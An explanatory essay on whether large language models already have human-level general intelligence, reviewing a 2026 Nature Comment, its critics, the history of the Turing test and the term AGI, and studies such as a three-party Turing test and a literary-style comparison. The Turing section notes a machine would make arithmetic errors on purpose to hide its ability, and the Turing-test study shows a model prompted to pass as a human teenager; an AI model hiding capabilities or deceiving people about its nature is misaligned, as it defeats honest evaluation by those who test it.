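# Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

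## What the question asks

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, data science and computer science at the University of California San Diego. Their article is a Comment, an invited opinion piece that reports no new experiments. They argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system with human-level competence across many kinds of cognitive task. Erika Johnson, in the university's own account of the article, explains their core reasoning that people credit one another with general intelligence because of what they can do, and that the best current models qualify by the same standard.

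Critics disagree about what is wrong with this argument. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object to the evidence, arguing that high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) do not establish flexible competence in the world. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to the inference. Engineers built LLMs and know the principle they run on, and he thinks that principle explains the outputs without any appeal to intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, objects to the question itself, arguing that "human-level intelligence" is a loose collection of abilities and so the question does not suit a yes-or-no answer.

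### What a large language model is

An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Out comes a probability for every token that might follow. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each position they nudge the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the quantity

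L = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | token₁, …, tokenₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions t in the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero, and each confident miss adds a lot. To produce an answer, the software draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The formula contains no grammar, arithmetic or chemistry, but predicting text well takes some of each. For example, the word after "the boiling point of ethanol is" depends on a fact about ethanol. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that next-word prediction is one narrow task, like chess, but an unusual one because doing it well requires knowledge of the world.

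A network that has had only this first stage continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further by showing it examples of helpful answers and having people rate its replies. With recent models, they also set mathematical and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, then reinforce the chains of steps that led to correct results. The claim that an LLM "only predicts the next word" still describes how every LLM produces its output, but it no longer describes what training rewards.

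Several later disputes start from details of this process. The training text is so large that it may contain a test question or a close variant, so a model that answers correctly may only be recalling the answer. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model keeps what it learns in a conversation only if the software around it saves notes. That software, called the harness, also gives the model its inputs and carries out its actions, so a test score may depend on the harness as well as the model. Developers choose the training data and the target, but nobody writes the procedures that the weights come to encode. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

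### Turing's game

Judging a machine by its conversation is an old idea. Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but abandoned it within a paragraph. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions came from common usage, the answer would come from an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a closely related but less ambiguous one.

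The replacement is about a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who puts written questions to both and has to decide which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong decision and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's part: will the interrogator go wrong as often as before? (The familiar version, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a computer, is a simplification.)

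Turing wanted a clean separation of physical from intellectual capacities, so answers are written to keep looks and voice from affecting the result. Questions can cover almost any subject. His samples include a chess endgame, a sum, and a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the witness waits half a minute and replies 105,621, though the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he writes later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. This is awkward in a test of intelligence, because the machine must hide some of what it can do in order to do well.

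Turing himself recognized that a machine might do something that deserves to count as thinking, yet lose the game because it differs so much from human thinking. He called this objection a very strong one, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. On this view, playing well counts in a machine's favor, but a machine that fails might still be thinking.

The paper's discussion of consciousness matters more for the present dispute, because the San Diego argument descends from it. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that this standard, taken strictly, would stop anyone from knowing that anyone else thinks, so people adopt a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also pointed out that teachers already use a version of his game in oral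 examinations, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine explaining why a sonnet should not compare anyone to a winter's day.

It is unclear whether Turing would have agreed with Chen and colleagues. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players in his imitation game correctly after five minutes. But he called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and predicted that the use of words would change until educated people could speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran observes that the word "intelligence" hardly occurs in Turing's paper after the title, and doubts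 that Turing would have assumed humans have *general* intelligence, as Chen and colleagues say he did. Turing can therefore be cited both by people who judge intelligence by performance and by people who think the question is a bad one.

### Where the term AGI came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" is much younger. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces it to 1997 and the physicist Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud, who was worried about arms races, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would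 otherwise be necessary. Under his definition, the systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace people at such work as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

The term came into circulation through a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin, not through the paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that his working title was "Real AI", but he thought it too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the phrase "lacked a certain pizazz", but he took it. He learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the term first.

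In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the term to distinguish their field from ordinary AI research, which by then mostly aimed at particular tasks. TRT World quotes their loose definition, in which an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created.

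These two early meanings differ in ways that still cause trouble. Gubrud's is about taking over human work. Goertzel and Pennachin require autonomy and new learning but set no human standard to reach, and Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI has historically meant. They are partly right, because the 2007 definition requires learning and self-direction, which no exam score measures. But the term never had a single agreed meaning. They also treat economic definitions, which are based on doing a large share of human work, as a recent reframing, though Gubrud's 1997 definition is already close to one.

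### Behaviour, function and mechanism

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition, because people who ask whether a system is intelligent may be asking about different things. They may be asking about its behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives to which inputs. They may be asking about the function of its inner states, meaning what causes them, how they affect one another, and what they cause the system to do. Or they may be asking about its mechanism, meaning how it is built, from what, and by what process.

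A pupil and a calculator both give 1,081 as the product of 23 and 47, so their behaviour on this question is identical. The pupil works out that 7 × 23 is 161 and 40 × 23 is 920, remembers both numbers and adds them. The calculator, which works in binary, splits 23 into 16 + 4 + 2 + 1 and adds 752, 188, 94 and 47. Described at that level, they share much of their function, since each forms partial products, stores them and sums them, but they share almost no mechanism, since one uses neurons and the other transistors. A second pupil has the same kind of brain as the first and gives the same answer, but she memorised it from a sheet and did not work out any partial products. She cannot answer 23 × 48, which was not on the sheet.

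The two pupils would have behaved differently if the teacher had asked one more question. The first pupil also behaves differently from the calculator once the questions go beyond sums. The pupil can say whether 1,081 sandwiches is a sensible order for a class of 23, while the calculator cannot take in the question. Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous, deny that a pocket calculator has general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic, and they can judge this from its behaviour alone.

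Philosophers have attached a doctrine to each of the first two notions. Behaviourism is the view that having a mental capacity means behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, including its relations to other inner states, regardless of what the system is made of. To a functionalist, pain is the state that injury produces and that in turn produces distress and efforts to make it stop, so a silicon machine could be in pain if something inside it played that role. Both doctrines leave room for intelligent machines. In AI, however, a "functional definition" of intelligence usually means a definition by what a system can do, which is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism.

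The standard argument against behaviourism uses an extreme version of the second pupil. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment at Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input. It would handle any task done through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could not exist, because there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible 100-character messages using 30 symbols, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin answers that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that giving the right outputs is not the same as being intelligent.

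This argument seems sound as a point about definitions, but it is weaker as an objection to using behaviour as *evidence* of intelligence. No real machine can hold the table, so any machine that copes with a wide enough range of new questions must be doing something else, and its answers give some information about what. Maudlin replies that LLMs are themselves unintelligent systems small enough to build, but that assumes the point in dispute.

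The same distinction applies to a complaint by Patrick Lin, another philosopher in that discussion, that the San Diego case seems to rest on behaviourism. Chen and colleagues can infer intelligence from behaviour without being behaviourists, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a fever without believing that an infection *is* a fever. The complaint has more force against their starting point, because they informally define general intelligence by behaviour, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

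We understand the function of LLMs less well than their behaviour or mechanism. Anyone can observe the behaviour, and engineers can describe the mechanism down to the chip. But the function depends on what the billions of trained weights compute, and we can't work that out from the training formula alone.

### Four positions and where they divide

The first position is that AGI is already here, because we accept behaviour as evidence of intelligence in one another and LLMs now provide plenty of that evidence. The second is that test scores do not show general competence. Its holders also accept behaviour as evidence, but want to see it in a wider range of conditions than benchmarks offer. The third is that it matters how the answers are produced, so a person and a program can perform identically and deserve different verdicts. Its holders disagree about whether what matters is function or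 mechanism. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue for both the second and third positions. The fourth, which *Turing cycles* defends, is that the question has no useful answer.

Researchers disagree, among other things, about which human a machine has to match. The result depends on whether the standard is an average adult, a well-educated one, an expert in each field or humanity's best. Fortune (2026) reports that a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, at 57 per cent on a scale based on the abilities of a well-educated person. Chen and colleagues require no more than individual people can show, and they judged that models of about the same generation met that standard.

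The other two questions are factual. One is whether high scores carry over to problems unlike those in training, as the first pupil's method carries over to 23 × 48. The other is whether competence at short, well-defined tasks carries over to jobs that last for days and to things the system has to learn as it goes. Good results on both would rule out anything like the memorised sheet, but they would not be enough to persuade Vannacci, who asks for behaviour that the known mechanism cannot account for.

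## The case that AGI is already here

The claim that AGI has arrived predates Chen and colleagues. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of that year had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared those chatbots with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Today's computers far exceed ENIAC in speed, memory and reliability, but it still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because programmers could use it for many kinds of work that its predecessors could not do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

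They listed five ways in which these models were general. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, did many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound as well as text, and conversed in dozens of languages. They could also take on a new task from a description or a few examples. This last ability matters most for the argument because it extends a model's range beyond the tasks in its training data to any task a user can describe. One example in the essay is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as *give* and *take*.

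Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed only that the models were competent at nearly any information task that humans can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in natural language and measure the result. Tidying a kitchen doesn't meet the language condition, and success at comforting a friend seems hard to measure. They also wanted a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a single yes or no.

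*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023) with making the central claim explicit, by showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The word "sparks" is more cautious, though, than saying that AGI is already here.

The models were much better by 2026, but newer results may not decide whether AI has human-level intelligence. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, commenting under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, wrote that in his opinion the answer had been yes for more than two years. If he is right, a good deal depends on the standard for human-level intelligence. Chen and colleagues mainly contribute an argument about what that standard should be.

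### The argument in five premises

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. A standard that no individual human meets is not a standard of general intelligence.
3. General intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, and clear cases show roughly how much is sufficient.
4. We infer general intelligence in other people from what they say and do.
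5. What current LLMs say and do supports the same inference.

Therefore, current LLMs have general intelligence.

"Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" assumes the first premise without defending it. In a passage that Kenny Easwaran quotes at Daily Nous, it acknowledges the view that even humans lack general intelligence, calls it coherent, and sets it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Chen's summary for Johnson is conditional on the premise: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

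The premise about individual humans rules out tests that everybody would fail. Chen told Johnson that people often expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, though no person can. One objection is that the individual is the wrong unit of comparison. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. A surgeon's competence does depend on textbooks, colleagues and lessons from centuries of other people's mistakes. But they were answering the claim that AI is about to *surpass* human intelligence. Matching one surgeon is a lower bar than matching the whole medical profession, and their argument doesn't show that the lower bar is the wrong one to use.

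A commenter at Leiter Reports also objects that the paper sets a low bar when that suits its argument. No human has an LLM's memory, computing power and data, and the commenter would expect a human who had them to do at least as well. He compares the paper's argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. This objection brings efficiency into a question about ability. But the amount of training data does affect the evidence, because a correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning if the model may have recalled it.

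The positive case rests on the premise about breadth and depth. Breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth means strong performance within them. The paper gives no threshold. It argues that any exact line would be arbitrary, but that we can still recognise that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. Similarly, we can call a man of 2.1 metres tall without setting a cut-off for tallness.

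That method works well for cases close to one end of the scale. It is less decisive for a system that resembles the human in some ways and the calculator in others, because then we have to know which resemblances matter. Most of the objections the paper answers identify a way in which LLMs differ from people and claim that the difference matters.

The philosopher Edward Feser objects to the definition of intelligence that the argument starts from. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) calls it circular because it explains intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks, which are usually understood as tasks that require intelligence. He also calls it too broad, because defining intelligence by performance doesn't distinguish it from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. Feser thinks intelligence is essentially the ability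 to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or science results from this ability but isn't what intelligence consists of.

The charge of circularity is the weaker objection, because the list of domains still works without the word "cognitive". The gold example is better, but it also suggests an answer. Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, because gold is far denser and flattens under a hammer, while pyrite shatters. Tests can be good evidence of something without stating its essence, as long as they separate it from imitations. Feser believes that no test of behaviour could do this for intelligence.

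The step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. The authors say that no single test is decisive, but that evidence accumulates for machines as it does for people.

But the same behaviour can be stronger evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who support the conclusion that AGI is already here, observe that when a person passes a law exam, we assume she can also handle related questions and has the broad competence people generally have. A model, however, may have been tuned to the exact types of question on the exam. So even under the same standard, the same score doesn't justify the same conclusion about both, and a machine has to be tested separately for some of the abilities we take for granted in a person.

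### What general intelligence does not require

Johnson reports four things that the authors say general intelligence does not require:

- **Perfection.** Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality.
- **Universality.** No individual can do every cognitive task. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and our inability to do so does not count against us.
- **Human similarity.** The human brain is only one form of cognitive architecture.
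- **Superintelligence.** A system need not exceed human abilities in order to match them.

General intelligence cannot require perfection, universality or superintelligence, because people have general intelligence and no individual person has any of these three. This argument seems right, and it answers many complaints about LLMs that only point to one thing they get wrong.

The authors need a different argument against requiring human similarity, because every human meets *that* standard. They argue that intelligence is a functional property, which different materials can realise. Feser accepts that intelligence need not look exactly as it does in us, but says that this does very little to support their conclusion. He imagines someone who claims that a stone is intelligent and who, when told that stones can't speak or reason, replies that intelligence need not copy human architecture. The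 reply is true but doesn't show that the stone is intelligent. The authors would presumably say that LLMs, unlike stones, do speak and solve problems. That is a fair answer, but it means that their case depends on the evidence of performance.

### Three levels of evidence

The authors sort that evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads (international competitions for the best school pupils), PhD-level problem-solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they judged that the leading LLMs had reached the first two levels. They did not think general intelligence required the third, because hardly any humans reach it.

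They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs now provide. This is true, since most people have never come close to winning an olympiad medal. But we also know that the person in front of us got to the meeting, recognised our face and will remember tomorrow what we agreed. The expert level adds harder problems but doesn't test these ordinary abilities. A system could rise through the levels by solving written problems alone, except for whatever "practical reasoning" includes, but the doubts about LLMs are mostly about other abilities.

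### Ten objections and the replies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The table gives each reply in its shortest form.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that recombine their training data. | They now solve new problems, and few people make revolutionary discoveries either. |
| They lack a model of the world. | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. |
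| They understand only words. | Leading models also learn from images and other data, and language itself carries knowledge of the world. |
| They have no bodies. | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. |
| They lack agency. | An oracle that answers only when asked can still be intelligent. |
| They have no sense of self. | Humans have one, but general intelligence does not require it. |
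| They learn inefficiently. | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year. |
| They hallucinate, stating falsehoods as fact. | People have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. |
| They bring too little economic benefit. | Profit may result from general intelligence but does not define it. |
| Their intelligence is alien. | Intelligence need not take the human form. |

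Most of the replies are either that people have the same fault, as with hallucination, or that the missing feature is one humans have but intelligence doesn't require, as with bodies and a sense of self. The replies about parrots, world models and words are claims about what LLMs can do, so evidence could refute them.

The reply about words leaves one problem that training on more images would not solve. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, says that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges cite the relevant facts and doctrines in their opinions, but at least some of their decisions rest on unstated views about policy or politics. A model can't learn those reasons from the opinions because they aren't there. Another commenter answered that this looks like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems correct about intelligence in general,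 but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the model to predict a court's decisions.

### Bodies

The embodiment objection is that general intelligence requires a body. The authors call this a human-centred bias that people apply only to AI. Their hypothetical counterexamples are the alien on the radio, a brain kept alive in a vat, and an entity that answers any question accurately but never moves. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life interacted with the world through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

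Will Conner, in the discussion at Daily Nous, finds the accusation of bias unfair. He knows of no serious expert who thinks that intelligence requires a *human* body, and says many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands the objection, bodies matter because general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. He also points out that Hawking was an embodied human being. His other complaint is that the argument switches between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". We might agree that the alien on the radio is intelligent without agreeing that it has general intelligence, which is what the argument has to establish.

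Hawking's case is also weaker than it looks because motor neurone disease began to paralyse him only after he had spent two decades walking, handling objects and watching what happened to them. His life shows that general intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without movement, as it would have had to in LLMs.

Conner's version of the objection is also easier for an LLM to meet than the original. If what matters is adapting to feedback, then a program that runs code, reads the error message and corrects the code is already adapting to some extent without a body. Whether it adapts well enough depends on how it performs on long tasks in unfamiliar environments, which experiments can measure.

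Daniel Story makes a different objection in the same discussion. The paper defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. That standard is itself human-centred, so he finds it odd to dismiss a requirement as human-centred when it comes from tasks that humans do. In his view, a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but would not have AGI under the paper's definition, because it would lack some core human abilities, such as motor control.

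The authors could reply that motor control is not cognitive, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), who are otherwise sympathetic to unusual minds, make that hard to defend. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they count grasping with five fingers and working out the positions of objects in a cluttered room among the capacities that require intelligence. They also note that leaving out vision would exclude a large part of most people's cognition. Story's objection to the definition therefore stands. The authors can avoid it by changing the definition, and they more or less do.

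### A sense of self

Without saved notes, an LLM carries nothing from one conversation to the next, and a change of instructions can make it present a different character. Critics argue that an LLM lacks general intelligence because it has no lasting self. The authors respond as they generally do, by separating what intelligence requires from what evolution happened to give humans.

Severe amnesia gives this answer some support. A patient who cannot form new memories may have little sense of her own recent life but still be able to follow an argument or finish a crossword. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already recommended treating intelligence separately from consciousness, partly because there is no agreed way to detect consciousness. Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't settle the question, because developers had trained ChatGPT and Google's Bard to say that they were not.

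A commenter at Leiter Reports argues that before asking whether "it" is intelligent, we have to know what "it" is. Immanuel Kant and Karl Marx had separate bodies, but he sees no similar natural reason to draw a line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between one person's conversation with GPT-5 and another's an hour later. He thinks companies drew those lines to make a product relatable, and that one could equally describe all the activity as a single mass of electrical events.

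This probably doesn't defeat the argument. We can say how strongly a chess program plays without deciding whether two copies of it are one player or two, and a set of weights together with its harness is definite enough to test. But the commenter's question exposes a gap in the evidence. Johnson cites a Turing-test result from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while another commenter in the Leiter thread cites an olympiad gold won by an enhanced version of Google's Gemini. These results don't show that one system is good at both conversation and mathematics, and the premise about breadth requires a single system to show the whole range.

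### Hallucination

An LLM hallucinates when it presents false information as fact, for example by citing a court case that never happened. The authors say that hallucination is becoming less common and would not rule out general intelligence anyway, since people have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions.

Elisa Freschi, at Daily Nous, thinks this reply relies on an ambiguity in the word "hallucinate". A person who hallucinates has a disturbed perception or memory. An LLM, she says, "just picks the wrong statistic correlate", so it can make completely different types of mistakes from ours. A tired lawyer may give the wrong year for a case, but is unlikely to invent the parties, the judge and a quotation without noticing.

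An LLM draws its correct answers, as well as its errors, from learned statistical relations, so Freschi's description cannot distinguish the model's errors from its knowledge. If relying on these relations means that the false citation involves no intelligence, the same is true of a correct citation, and the objection is no longer about hallucination. Her observation that LLM errors are of a different type from human errors is more useful, because it means that our experience of human error is a poor guide to when a model will fail.

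Another commenter there, nikolasdi, thinks this matters because an LLM's errors are completely unpredictable, whereas a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out. He bets that her warnings would match her actual errors. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* comes close to defining intelligence this way, describing it as an inner state that produces and resolves doubt in order to weigh evidence.

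"Completely unpredictable" is probably too strong, and researchers can measure this by asking a model how confident it is and comparing the answers with its error rate. Still, this objection is better than the one the paper answers, because pointing out that people also make mistakes doesn't address the complaint that a system doesn't know when it is likely to be making one. Even so, a poor sense of one's own limits seems to be a defect of intelligence rather than proof of its absence, since many confident people have it too.

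### Alien intelligence

The last objection is that whatever LLMs have is too unlike human intelligence to count as the same thing. The authors accept that LLMs are alien, calling them "both more alien and more human than anyone imagined", but deny that this disqualifies them. One reader at Leiter Reports concluded from this passage that the authors do not really claim that LLMs have *human* intelligence.

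A commenter in the same thread gave the example of the economist Gary Smith, who asked several models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. According to the commenter, the models drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. No child who could draw that well would do this. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, suspected that developers had trained the image component separately and joined it on afterwards. If so, the error is weak evidence about the rest of the system.

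Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend odd minds more fully than the short reply in the Comment does. They distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses like ours, from "strange" intelligence, which may combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, even within one domain. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments. On this account, every mind has blind spots. Humans have a very small working memory and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge our intelligence by our echolocation. So a strange error, by itself, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

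*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many arguments from such errors rest on the faulty assumption that a mind either has a capacity at the human level or lacks it entirely. For example, researchers have concluded that LLMs do not think because they fail on enlarged logic puzzles, and that LLMs cannot represent beliefs because they fail on altered stories about other people's beliefs. These conclusions would follow if the capacities were all-or-nothing, but if they come in degrees, a failure shows only that the capacity is limited.

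These are good replies to the objection, but they also weaken the evidence for AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to success. An IQ test may indicate wider abilities in humans, because human abilities tend to go together, but it does not justify the same conclusion about a machine, whose abilities may be related differently. The stranger the intelligence, the less one can infer from an olympiad medal about anything except olympiad problems. An advocate of AGI cannot use strangeness to excuse an LLM's failures and then interpret its successes as if they were a human's. LLM behaviour supports the same inference as human behaviour only if the two kinds of mind are fairly similar, and the reply to the alien objection is that they need not be.

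The solution is to test more abilities directly and infer less from each. The argument's emphasis on breadth partly does this, but it also makes the argument take longer and resemble less the everyday judgement that a stranger on a train is intelligent.

### Did the standard change?

Story suspected that the authors' notion of intelligence shifts during the article, and the wording supports this. They start from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Later they require "sufficient breadth and depth", and then, in a phrase that *Turing cycles* quotes, they credit AI with "core cognitive abilities" at levels comparable to human general intelligence.

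Whether this matters depends on what "a human can do" means. It could mean everything that at least one human can do, including heart surgery, simultaneous interpreting and proving new theorems. No individual comes close to meeting that standard, so the premise about individual humans rightly excludes it. It could also mean what an ordinary person can do, such as finding the kitchen in an unfamiliar house, remembering last week's conversation and getting better at a job over a month. Ordinary people do nearly all of these things, so the premise gives no reason to relax this second standard.

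The later wording does relax the requirement. A system could be strong in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and still fail at a sizeable part of the ordinary person's list. On a natural reading, it would have sufficient breadth and depth without being able to do almost everything a human can. The change rests on imagined cases such as the alien, the brain in a vat and the oracle, where Conner thinks the authors confuse intelligence with general intelligence.

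They are open about the change. They call the first definition informal and a starting point, and in a passage that a reader quotes at Leiter Reports, they say they prefer to refine the concept from cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", instead of stipulating a definition. That is a respectable way to do philosophy, but it means their conclusion should be read in the later sense. They make a serious argument that LLMs are broadly and deeply capable, and much closer to people than to calculators, but they have not argued that LLMs can do almost everything an ordinary person can do with her mind.

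The label "AGI" makes the difference easy to miss. *Turing cycles* objects to the switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" in this argument, because "AGI" brings to mind C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*, robots that can find their way around the physical world.

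## The experiments behind that case

The Comment's claims about what LLMs say and do depend on other people's studies. Chen and colleagues cite a Turing test, a comparison of literary prose, olympiad medals, theorems that LLMs helped mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses that held up in experiments. They also rely on technical work on whether LLMs can learn a pattern from examples and whether training in one subject helps with another. Some of these studies support the conclusion much more strongly than others. The most striking mathematics came out eight months after the Comment.

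### Five minutes of chat

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a three-party Turing test. (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the same university as the Comment's Leon Bergen.) An interrogator had five minutes to exchange typed messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a program, then had to say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

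The table shows how often interrogators picked the program as the human. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
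| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The 73 per cent in the Comment is GPT-4.5's result when it was prompted to play a persona. The prompt described a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, leaves out full stops and apostrophes, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. When GPT-4.5 was given no persona and told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

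Jones and Bergen don't think it matters that the models needed the prompt, because much of LLMs' capability comes from how easily they adapt to a new role. That seems right, since staying in character is an ability. But this character also makes the test easier, because a shy teenager who answers in four words and claims to know little gives an interrogator hardly anything to probe.

The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and intelligence only indirectly.

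Interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 with its persona only 27 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent maximum that Turing forecast. Progress was also quick. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier online test in which GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games and human participants in 66 per cent. But as evidence of general intelligence, the GPT-4.5 result shows only that an LLM can keep up a short, casual conversation.

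### Prose in another writer's style

The Comment's claim that readers preferred literary texts by LLMs to those by human experts comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Whether it is true depends on which readers and which models it refers to.

In the study, 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote excerpts from the same prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared excerpts in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work.

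The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio is roughly

OR = (p / (1 − p))²,

because it divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means that readers chose the AI text 58 per cent of the time. The table gives the probabilities. Those for the fine-tuned models are the paper's own estimates, and those for the prompted models come from applying the formula to its odds ratios.

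| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

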